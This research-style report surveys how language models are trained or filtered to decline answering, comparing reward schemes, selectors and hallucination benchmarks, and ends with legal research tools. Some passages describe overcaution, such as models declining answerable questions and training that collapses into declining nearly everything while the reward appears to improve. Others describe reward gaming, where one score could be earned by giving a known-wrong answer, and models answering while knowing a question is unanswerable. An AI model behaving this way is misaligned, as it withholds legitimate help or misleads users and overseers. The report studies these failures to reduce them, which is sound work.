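Stating a penalty in the prompt raised models' scores only modestly. Developers can go further and build the decision to decline into the system. They can either train the model to write "I don't know" when its answer would probably be wrong, or leave the model unchanged and add a selector, a separate program that scores each finished answer and withholds the doubtful ones. The certified thresholds described earlier are one way to set a selector's cut-off.

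Training can improve both a model's answers and its decisions about when to decline. A selector is easier to adjust, because a developer can change its threshold at any time, whereas changing how often a trained model declines usually requires retraining. Prompts can be used instead of either method. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models rate their knowledge before answering. This cut wrong answers from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions, but about two-thirds of the declines were unnecessary.

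### Rewards for correct, declined and wrong answers

The simplest training method is imitation. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version called R-Tuning, which samples 256 answers to each training question and, if none is correct, teaches the model to reply "I don't know". The training questions were about facts, but the model also learned to decline maths problems it could solve. It solved 83% of a set of school maths problems before this training and declined 91% of them afterwards.

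Reinforcement learning gives the model feedback on its own responses instead. The model writes several responses to a question, and a grader gives each one a reward. Training then makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In TruthRL, the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and -1 for a wrong answer.

Suppose the model writes two responses, one that declines and one that is wrong. If everything except a correct answer gets −1, both score the same and the model learns nothing from comparing them. TruthRL gives the decline 0 and the wrong answer −1, for an average of −0.5, so training makes the decline more likely and the wrong answer less likely. In larger groups, a decline scores above the average whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Training therefore favors declining when the model's chance of being right is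 below 50%, the same threshold as in Chow's rule with an error penalty of 1.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to help it.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Same reward for declining as for a wrong answer | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
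| TruthRL, declining earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| TruthRL, declining earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| TruthRL, declining earns +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

The model trained for accuracy alone almost never declined. Compared with it, the standard version of TruthRL gave about 4 fewer correct answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, TruthRL declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while the accuracy-trained model got nearly the whole subset wrong.

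### How a reward produces a model that always guesses or always declines

Chow's rule extends to any set of rewards. If a correct answer earns C, a decline D and a wrong answer W, an answer with a probability p of being right beats declining when

p > (D − W)/(C − W).

If declining earns no more than a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. If declining earns as much as a correct answer, the threshold is 100% and the model should never answer. The three TruthRL versions in the table have thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%.

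Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0 to 20. With no penalty, the model almost never declined and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and it declined 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined everything.

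A penalty of 20 sets a strict threshold of about 95%, but a model could still do better than declining everything, which earns zero. The model trained with a penalty of 10 would have earned an average of 0.56 points per puzzle under a penalty of 20. That model had also come close to declining everything early in training, when it declined 97% of the easy puzzles, but that rate later fell to 10%.

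*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can get stuck like this. Suppose 40% of the training questions are easy, and the model gets 95% of the easy questions right but only 20% of the hard ones. With an error penalty of 4, the model on average gains 0.75 by answering an easy question and loses 3 by answering a hard one.

| Policy | Average reward per question |
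|---|---|
| Answer everything | −1.50 |
| Decline everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | +0.30 |

Answering hard questions lowers the average reward so much that the quickest way to raise it is to answer less often on all questions. If the model's tendency to answer is partly shared between questions, training suppresses answers to the easy ones too. Once the model hardly ever answers, it gives almost no correct answers, so there is little reward to reverse the trend. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back toward its original behavior, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull fades along with the reward signal. Meanwhile, training appears to be working because the average reward rises from −1.50 to 0.

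The researchers reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps, in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented the collapse. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, collapsed just as fast and began to answer again only after more than 6,000 steps.

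Che and colleagues chose training questions on which answering everything would lose points, and the model could decline only with its first word. Other training runs may not meet these conditions. For example, the untrained Llama in the TruthRL table gave more correct answers than wrong ones, so with a penalty of 1 it gained slightly by answering.

A common way of scaling rewards can also cancel the penalty chosen for wrong answers. Many training programs, including TruthRL's, subtract the group's average reward from each reward, then divide by the spread of rewards in the group. If four of five responses decline and the fifth answers, the answer scores +2 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 100. A model that rarely answers therefore learns as if the penalty were 1, and starts answering questions when its chance of being right is only slightly above 50%.

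As a remedy, Che and colleagues have the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and they apply a confidence threshold only when the system is in use. The confidence score is 1 minus the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). This score alone would encourage bad answers, because a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average by reporting 30% but could earn a full point by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0%. They therefore add 2 points for each correct answer. With this scheme, the small model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% instead of collapsing.

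### A reward built on the whole risk-coverage curve

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, also keep the model answering, but they reward it for putting its answers in the right order. At each step the training program collects 1,536 responses and ranks them by the confidence the model stated. A response ranked r from the bottom among N gets the weight

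1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1).

The model's reward for a response is the response's weight if it is correct and minus that weight if it is wrong. In the ten-answer example from the first section, the most confident answer has a weight of 2.93 and the least confident has a weight of 0.10. The three errors, at numbers 5, 8 and 10, have weights of 0.85, 0.34 and 0.10. Their sum, 1.28, divided by ten equals the area under the risk-coverage curve, 0.128. Errors near the top of the ranking add the most to the area because they count at almost every level of coverage. Only errors contribute to the area, so Luo and colleagues added a matching reward for correct answers.

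They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining several facts. The area under the curve (lower is better) was 0.44 with the curve-based reward, 0.51 with a reward that combines correctness with calibration, and 0.56 with a reward based on correctness alone. Among the 10% of answers with the highest confidence, 66.0% were right with the curve-based reward, 53.5% with the calibration reward, and 45.5% with the correctness reward. The calibration reward gave more accurate probabilities, with an average gap of 5 percentage points between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The gap was 24 points with the curve-based reward, which depends only on the order of the answers.

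Luo and colleagues used medical exam questions for a test meant to resemble situations where errors have serious consequences. They set each model's threshold on half of the questions, aiming for 75% accuracy, and measured the result on the other half. The model trained with the curve-based reward answered 38 of the 1,273 test questions (3.0%) and got 30 right (78.9%). The model trained with the calibration reward answered 18 (1.4%) and got 13 right (72.2%), so getting one more of those 18 right would have put it above the target. Both models had to decline at least 97% of the questions to get near 75% accuracy.

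### Both designs on Qwen3-14B

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried both designs on one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. They asked for an answer only when confidence exceeded a threshold t. A correct answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t and declining 0. This is Chow's scoring on a different scale. They tested thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which they had used when training the model to decline.

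They compared four versions of reinforcement learning. Version A compared responses in groups of four, and version B in groups of eight. Version C also used groups of eight, but trained on each question at three thresholds instead of one. Version D was the same as C, except that the penalty in the reward stayed fixed regardless of the threshold in the prompt. They ran each version three times with different random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training.

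The selector design left the original model's answers unchanged. A simple filter prompted the model to judge whether its own answer was true, then converted the reply into a probability using 500 TriviaQA questions with known answers. The learned selector was a second, adapted copy of Qwen3-14B, trained to predict correctness from 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, also in three runs.

The table shows results averaged over the two thresholds and the three seeds. The first figure in each pair is coverage and the second is accuracy on answered questions. Scores are points per 100 questions.

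| System | TriviaQA | Score | NQ-Open | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold stated in the prompt | 79%, 57% | −14.1 | 57%, 26% | −27.9 |
| Trained, version A | 28%, 71% | −0.9 | 13%, 44% | −3.8 |
| Trained, version B | 31%, 74% | −0.1 | 13%, 46% | −3.6 |
| Trained, version C | 28%, 78% | +0.9 | 10%, 52% | −2.3 |
| Trained, version D | 46%, 69% | −2.7 | 23%, 42% | −7.7 |
| Simple filter | 20%, 77% | +2.4 | 11%, 36% | −3.1 |
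| Learned selector | 31%, 86% | +4.2 | 10%, 57% | −1.2 |
| Decline everything | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector beat the simple filter by 1.6 to 2.0 points in all three runs. In a control test, the filter got the same 8,000 labeled answers as the selector and did not improve, so the gain came from what the selector learned about questions and answers, not from better-adjusted probabilities.

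All four trained versions did much better than the prompt alone, but the differences between them depended on the seed. Matching the penalty to the stated threshold gained 5.1 and 7.5 points in two runs and lost 1.9 in the third. Terven and colleagues call their reinforcement-learning results inconclusive. One difficulty is that when every response in a group is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their rewards by the same amount. Training subtracts the group average, which cancels that change, so the model learns nothing about the penalty until it sometimes declines.

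The selector was also trained on more questions (2,000) than each reinforcement-learning run (504). Even so, its three training runs took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into a search engine, none of which had been used to train or calibrate the selector. No system scored above zero on them, so declining every question would have been better. The selector still separated right answers from wrong ones better than the filter did, but its probabilities were too high for the new questions. With a threshold of 85%, about a third of its answers were wrong.

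Some of these errors came from the grading program, which accepted an answer only if it exactly matched a listed one. One of the researchers reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that the program had marked 40 correct ones wrong. Correcting those labels barely changed the TriviaQA result but raised the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.4, close enough to zero that the true value could be positive. The sample over-represented some kinds of response by design, so the effect of strict grading on the whole test is unknown.

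### Why coverage has to match

The filter's 20% coverage on TriviaQA is the average of its results at two thresholds. It answered 40% of the questions at a threshold of 65%, but only two of 2,000 at a threshold of 85%. At the 65% threshold, the selector answered about 41% of the questions, and 84% of its answers were right, compared with 77% of the filter's. Both worked on the same answers and kept nearly the same number, so this gap can only come from the selector being better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

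When two models answer different shares of the questions, their results don't show which is better at recognizing its own errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, against 8% for the second, but it answers only 5% correctly, against 72%. The second model might also get 99% right if a developer limited it to the 5% of questions it is most confident about.

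Zhang and colleagues therefore set the selector's threshold so that its coverage matches that of a model trained to decline, then compare the error rates among answers. They also separate two reasons why one system can do better, which are that it chooses better when to decline and that it answers more accurately. For example, the original model might get 40 of 100 questions wrong, and the selector and the trained model might each decline 30 questions, including 24 of those 40. The selector then makes 16 errors in 70 answers, or 23%. The trained model is no better at choosing when to decline, but it makes only 12 errors, or 17%, because its training has corrected five other answers and spoiled one.

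TruthRL showed almost exactly this pattern across three models and three sets of factual questions. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. The figure was 85% for a selector that measured how much ten sampled answers differed in meaning, and 59% for one that used only the probability of the answer's words. TruthRL made fewer errors than either selector because its answers were better.

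This suggested training a model only for accuracy and then adding a selector. The selector here is a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts correctness from the answering model's internal activity. Each row of the table gives the average share of answers that were wrong at the coverage of the method named in that row. UCPO is a newer method that adjusts the reward for declining during training.

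| Method trained to decline | That method | Original model with a probe | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A probe on the original model was enough to beat R-Tuning and UCPO. Against TruthRL, accuracy training combined with a probe won 17 of 27 comparisons, with an average advantage of 1.5 percentage points. That advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where it was 5 points, and TruthRL was slightly better on average on the other two models. The evidence therefore suggests that training a model to decline and filtering its answers work about equally well, though the filter is easier to control.

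Zhang and colleagues found that adjusting the reward for declining was a poor way to control how often a model declines. Raising the reward from −1 to −0.9 should make a model decline only questions it has less than a 5% chance of answering correctly, but coverage (the share of questions it answers) fell abruptly. Raising it from −0.5 to +0.5 should move that threshold from 25% to 75%, but coverage changed by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. The same change lowered coverage by 18 points in Wei and colleagues' own experiment, so the reward has some effect in some training runs. Mohamadi and colleagues tried training one model to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated, but it responded only weakly to the stated penalty.

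### Questions that have no answer

All of these experiments use questions with a known answer that the model may get wrong. People also ask questions that nobody could answer as written. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. It contains 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should decline. Some lack necessary details or rest on a false premise. Others have no known answer, depend on opinion, are unclear about what the user wants, or concern events after the model's training.

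The study covered 20 models, most of them from 2024. How often they declined ranged from almost always, on one set of questions that nobody can answer, to almost never, on medical cases with missing information. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Expressing uncertainty or adding caveats also counted as declining. A language model graded the responses, and its grades matched human labels 88% of the time.

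Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in writing, reduced declining by an average of 24% when Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models with versions that lacked it. Declining also fell in maths and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. The researchers tested this by deleting everything except the final question from ordinary problems. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, sometimes after writing in their reasoning that it was missing. Giving them more room to reason raised their accuracy on answerable problems but generally made them decline less.

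A likely cause is that reasoning training, like most tests, usually gives credit only for correct final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared models saved at successive stages of training and found that the stage using this kind of reward made them decline less often.

Newer models show a similar effect. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about features added to the video game Minecraft after the models were trained. With reasoning switched on and no access to documents, eight of 13 models admitted ignorance less often, by 14 percentage points on average, and none admitted it more often. Neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly related to how often it declined. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports that, in robot tasks, more reasoning effort made OpenAI's GPT 5.4 models less likely to decline instructions they should not have followed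 as given.

In the Minecraft test, many of the lost declines became denials that an item existed. Asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the item does not exist and so gives none. The armor was in the game by then, but the model's information was too old to include it. Thakur and colleagues count such replies as failures because something missing from old information may still exist. When they counted these denials as declines instead, the result for reasoning changed, so the finding depends partly on what counts as an honest "I don't know".

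*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight of the most recent models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science with an option to decline. When the correct answer was among the options, the rate of declining ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, with Claude models between 36% and 49%. When the correct answer was replaced with a wrong one, declining rose by only 5 percentage points on average, although a model that knows the subject should then decline nearly every time. Only the two largest increases, about 11 points each for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were statistically significant. A high rate of declining in these models is therefore weak evidence that they notice when no option is right.

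### How a familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

A model can fail to decline even when it has the relevant information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often register internally that a problem cannot be solved, but still give an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced one way this kind of internal signal works and fails. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by identifying features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and working out how these features strengthen or suppress one another.

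This model declines by default. A user's question activates features that lead toward a reply such as "I can't answer that". Other features respond to familiar names and suppress this default, so when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball". When the name is Michael Batkin, which the researchers made up, the model declines because nothing suppresses the default. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features while asking about Batkin, the model replied that he played chess.

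The same failure can happen without interference, because a model can recognize a name without knowing the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that other people wrote. The familiar name had suppressed the model's default of declining, and it then produced a plausible title. It would probably have declined if asked about an obscure researcher. This explains why some false answers concern well-known people, but it does not explain every hallucination. The researchers studied a few examples in one model, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

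Separate experiments on five other models confirm that internal activity can control declining, though they do not test the role of names. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in each model's internal activity that is linked to declining. Pushing the activity in that direction made four of the models decline 83% to 97% of answerable questions outright, compared with 1% to 6% for a random direction. The fifth, Qwen 3.5, more often declined and attempted an answer in the same response. Pushing the opposite way on unanswerable questions reduced outright declines to 4% to 16% in all five models, and most responses became direct answers.

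## Two leading models compared on the AA-Omniscience benchmark

Most of the training experiments in the last section used small models. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark, which covers the leading commercial models. It measures how many facts a model knows and how often it declines to answer when it doesn't know.

In the results from late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gives about 21 more correct answers per 100 questions than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but also seven or eight more wrong ones. Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

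### How Artificial Analysis asks and grades the questions

The original benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI program wrote the questions from authoritative publications and removed or revised any that were too easy or ambiguous (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). For example, one question asked which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law, and the program revised it to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

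Models answer from memory, without a search engine. Their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each response one of four grades. Jackson and colleagues chose it because its grades matched human grades more closely than those of three other models did.

One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The grader marks the question as not attempted if the model replies that it would need to check a reliable source to be certain, or if it asks for more context.

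Let c, p and i be the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and a the number of declines. The two main measures are

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a).

The net score is Chow's scoring with an error penalty of 1. A score of zero means that the model gave as many wrong answers as correct ones, or that it declined every question. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, not the chance that a given answer is wrong.

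### What changed in version 1.1

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1. It removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, and questions it had made public, which developers could have used for training (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. The new set has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

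Removing easy questions lowers most scores even if the models stay the same. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and declines 25. If the company removes 20 questions that the model got right, the model's accuracy falls from 50% to 37.5% and its net score from 25 to about 6. Its accuracy on answered questions falls from 67% to 55%, while its hallucination rate stays at 50%.

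The actual change was much smaller. Net scores were 2 points lower on average, but the median difference was only 0.6, so some models must have lost far more than others. Subtracting a fixed amount from an old score therefore won't reliably give the new one.

### Where the two models stand

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at the highest setting for effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of questions answered incorrectly, which was 12%. Claude answered 91% of the questions either correctly or incorrectly, and 87% of those answers were correct. Its hallucination rate, the share of incorrect answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, was about 57%.

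Two settings of Gemini 4 Carbon are easy to confuse. The leaderboard gives Carbon at medium effort a hallucination rate of 4%. At high effort, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 11%, an accuracy of 58% and a net score of 54. The high-effort figures imply that Carbon answered about 4.5% of all questions incorrectly. It therefore answered about 62.5% of the questions in total, and 93% of those answers were right.

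The table adds two models from the same article. Gemini 4 Argon is an earlier Google model, and Claude Opus 5.5 led the benchmark before Carbon appeared.

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partially correct | Accuracy on answered questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | 12% | 9% | 87% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% | 50% |
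| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 4.5% | 37.5% | 93% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% | 4% |

The calculation counts partially correct answers as declines, so it slightly understates coverage and overstates accuracy on answered questions. If the remaining 9% of Claude Fable's responses were all partially correct, it would have answered every question and got 79% fully right. Because of rounding, Claude Fable's wrong answers could be 11% to 13% of all questions, which puts its hallucination rate between about 51% and 63%.

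The available figures give only an upper limit on how often Carbon answered wrongly at medium effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) lists Carbon among the models that got at least 45% of the questions right. The article doesn't name the effort setting, but the hallucination rate it reports matches the one for medium effort. That rate covers only the questions Carbon didn't get right, which are at most 55% of the total, so Carbon answered at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly. At least 95% of the answers it gave were therefore right. The claim in the article's summary that Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time" makes errors sound about twice as common as they were.

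The effort setting seems to affect the two models differently. Raising Carbon's effort from medium to high nearly tripled its hallucination rate. Claude Fable answered 77% of the questions correctly at high effort and 79% at maximum effort, while its wrong answers stayed at 12% or 13% of all questions. A developer who wants fewer wrong answers from Carbon may therefore do better with a lower effort setting, but lowering it would hardly help with Claude Fable.

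### How the error penalty changes the ranking

The table gives the scores of three of the models per 100 questions at four error penalties.

| Error penalty | Claude Fable 5.2, max | Gemini 4 Carbon, high | Gemini 4 Argon, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 58 | 48 |
| 1 | 67 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 43 | 45 | 42 |
| 9 | −29 | 18 | 29 |

Claude Fable leads Carbon as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 2.8 times the credit for a correct one. Because the published figures are rounded, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 3.2. Argon, the oldest and least knowledgeable of the three, overtakes Carbon when the penalty reaches about 4 times the credit. Above about 6.6 times, Claude Fable scores below zero, which means having no answers would be better than acting on all of its answers.

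A historian who looks for leads and checks each one in an archive loses only a few minutes to a wrong answer. Claude Fable suits that work because it gives 21 more correct answers per 100 questions than Carbon. A website that gives drug doses to people who can't check them needs a much higher penalty for wrong answers, which favors Carbon or Argon. But about one in 24 of Argon's answers on the benchmark was wrong, far too many for drug doses. The website's developers would also need to test the model on their own questions, as the methods for certifying error limits require.

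Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may suit systems with search tools, because a decline can trigger a search. In such a system, Carbon would send up to 37.5% of the benchmark's questions to the search tool. Claude Fable would send at most 9%, and would answer another 12% wrongly without searching.

Claude Fable also costs more to run. Artificial Analysis tests both models on its broader Intelligence Index, which consists largely of long tasks such as programming. An average task cost $7.76 with Carbon at its standard price and $26.54 with Claude Fable, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Short factual questions cost much less, but these figures suggest that Claude Fable's extra knowledge is expensive.

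These comparisons place each model at a single point on the accuracy-coverage plane, so they don't show which has the better curve. A developer could add a selector to Claude Fable that withholds its least certain answers. To match Carbon's 58 correct and 4.5 wrong answers per 100 questions, the selector would have to withhold 28 or 29 of Claude's 91 answers, including seven or eight of its 12 errors. Withholding the same number at random would remove about four errors. A selector that found errors at twice the rate of chance would therefore match Carbon, and a better one would put Claude Fable ahead even at high penalties.

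The best model can also vary by field. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A hospital or law firm should look at the results for its own field before the overall score.

### Why a low hallucination rate can mislead

LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. Its name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, and Artificial Analysis classes any openly available model with up to 4 billion as "tiny". A model that knows very little can reach a rate this low by declining almost everything. For example, a model that got 5% of the questions right and 7.6% wrong and declined the rest would have a hallucination rate of 8%, even though 60% of its answers would be wrong.

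Jackson and colleagues' results include a real case of this kind. In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 26%, with an accuracy of 16%. It gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 correct ones, so someone who received an answer was more likely to be misled than informed, even though the model declined or only partially answered about 62% of the questions.

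The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Carbon at high effort learned the answers to 30 of the 37.5 questions per 100 that it declines or answers only partially. Its accuracy would rise from 58% to 88% with no new errors. But the number of questions it did not answer correctly would fall from 42 to 12, and its 4.5 wrong answers would be a larger share of them, so its hallucination rate would rise from 11% to about 38%.

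Needless declines also distort the hallucination rate, because they lower accuracy but improve the rate by enlarging its denominator. The rate is still useful for its intended purpose, measuring how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't produce the right one. Accuracy on answered questions is more relevant to a user deciding whether to trust an answer.

Meta's cheap Muse Ember models show why the two measures should be read together. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember 1.1 scores 41 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the new version attempts more questions than the one it replaced four weeks earlier. Accuracy rose from 21.1% to 25.0%, and the hallucination rate rose from 17.4% to 24.2%. Per 100 questions, the update added about four correct answers and slightly more than four wrong ones. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, the net score fell from about 7.4 to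 6.9. Both versions have a far lower hallucination rate than Claude Fable, but only about 60% of the answers they give are right.

The choice of measure also affects the overall ranking of models. AA-Omniscience accounts for 15 of the 100 points in the Intelligence Index. Ten depend on accuracy and five on the hallucination rate, and the net score isn't used. Under this formula, Claude Fable and Carbon at high effort each earn about 10 of the 15 points, although their net scores are 13 points apart. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and earn 5 points. GPT-5 would earn slightly less, based on its November 2025 results of 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate.

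### Progress since November 2025

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models when the benchmark launched, and only three scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus was first with 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead, and The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reported that four of 40 models had a positive score.

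On a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which used the original questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first with a net score of 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20, so it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort share the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

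Scores from different versions of the benchmark can't be compared exactly, but the newer questions lowered scores on average, so easier questions can't explain the rise. Anthropic's and Google's models improved in different ways. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% of the questions right and about 31% wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 gets more than twice as many right and fewer than half as many wrong, mainly because it knows more. Its hallucination rate is higher, at about 57% compared with 48% or 49% for the older model.

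Google's improvement came mostly from declining more often. Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of about 56% on the original questions and, according to The Decoder, a hallucination rate of 88%, which means it answered almost 40% of the questions wrongly. At high effort, Carbon has a similar accuracy of 58% but answers fewer than 5% wrongly. These results show that a developer can make a leading model decline much more often without losing most of its correct answers, but they don't show how Google did it.

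Google has released a newer model than Carbon, Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranks Neon third on the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and one point above Carbon.

### How far the results carry over to ordinary use

AA-Omniscience consists of hard questions with short answers, so its error rates are weak evidence of how consistently a model answers easy ones. Error rates also vary with the source of the questions. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3 Pro, working from memory, got 76.4% right on a test of difficult Wikipedia facts in Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark, about 20 points more than on AA-Omniscience.

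The benefit of declining appears on both. In the Wikipedia test, GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and got 64.3% of the rest right. OpenAI's older o3 model declined only 1.9% and got 58.2% of the rest right. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 therefore gave about one fewer correct answer than o3 and ten fewer wrong ones.

A search engine raises accuracy further but doesn't remove the problem. On a separate set of FACTS questions that models answered with web search, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% and GPT-5 77.7%.

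Conversations add another difficulty, because a model can build on its own earlier mistakes. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by further turns. The models had to cite a source for their factual claims. An automated judge then searched the web and read the cited documents, including full papers, to check whether they supported the claims.

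The best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. This rate measures unsupported content in long responses, so it can't be compared with the rates on AA-Omniscience, and Claude Opus 4.5 is about a year older than Claude Fable 5.2. But the test can detect when a model cites a real court ruling or paper and misstates what it says, which a test of short answers from memory cannot.

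## Legal research tools sold as free of hallucination

Judges can fine lawyers for filings that misstate court rulings. In 2023, companies began selling lawyers AI assistants that answer from a library of real cases and statutes, and several claimed that this prevented hallucinations.

The American company Casetext came closest to promising a correct answer or none. Its assistant, CoCounsel, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Casetext claimed that CoCounsel did not make up facts, because the company required it to answer from reliable sources "or not to answer at all". COHUBICOL, a research project that studies legal technology, doubted this, since a model can write something false even when its source is accurate. Casetext's own terms of use made customers responsible for checking the output.

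### A promise about sources and a promise about answers

LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States, made a narrower promise for its assistant, Lexis+ AI, that covered only linked citations. In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, Wellen wrote for the company that "our promise is not perfection" but that every linked citation was free of hallucination. A link meant that the citation led to a real document in the company's database, and users were to check unlinked citations themselves.

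This promise is about sources and does not cover whether the answer is true or whether the cited case supports it. The difference is easy to miss. The headline of LawNext's *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023) referred to hallucination-free answers, while the article quoted a promise about citations.

A program can ensure that every source it cites exists by looking up each citation before showing it. But as Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucination-Free?*, a tool could also meet that standard by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, even when the case was irrelevant. No similar lookup can establish that an answer about the law is right, and legal questions are rarely stated formally enough for a proof checker.

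### Where retrieval can go wrong

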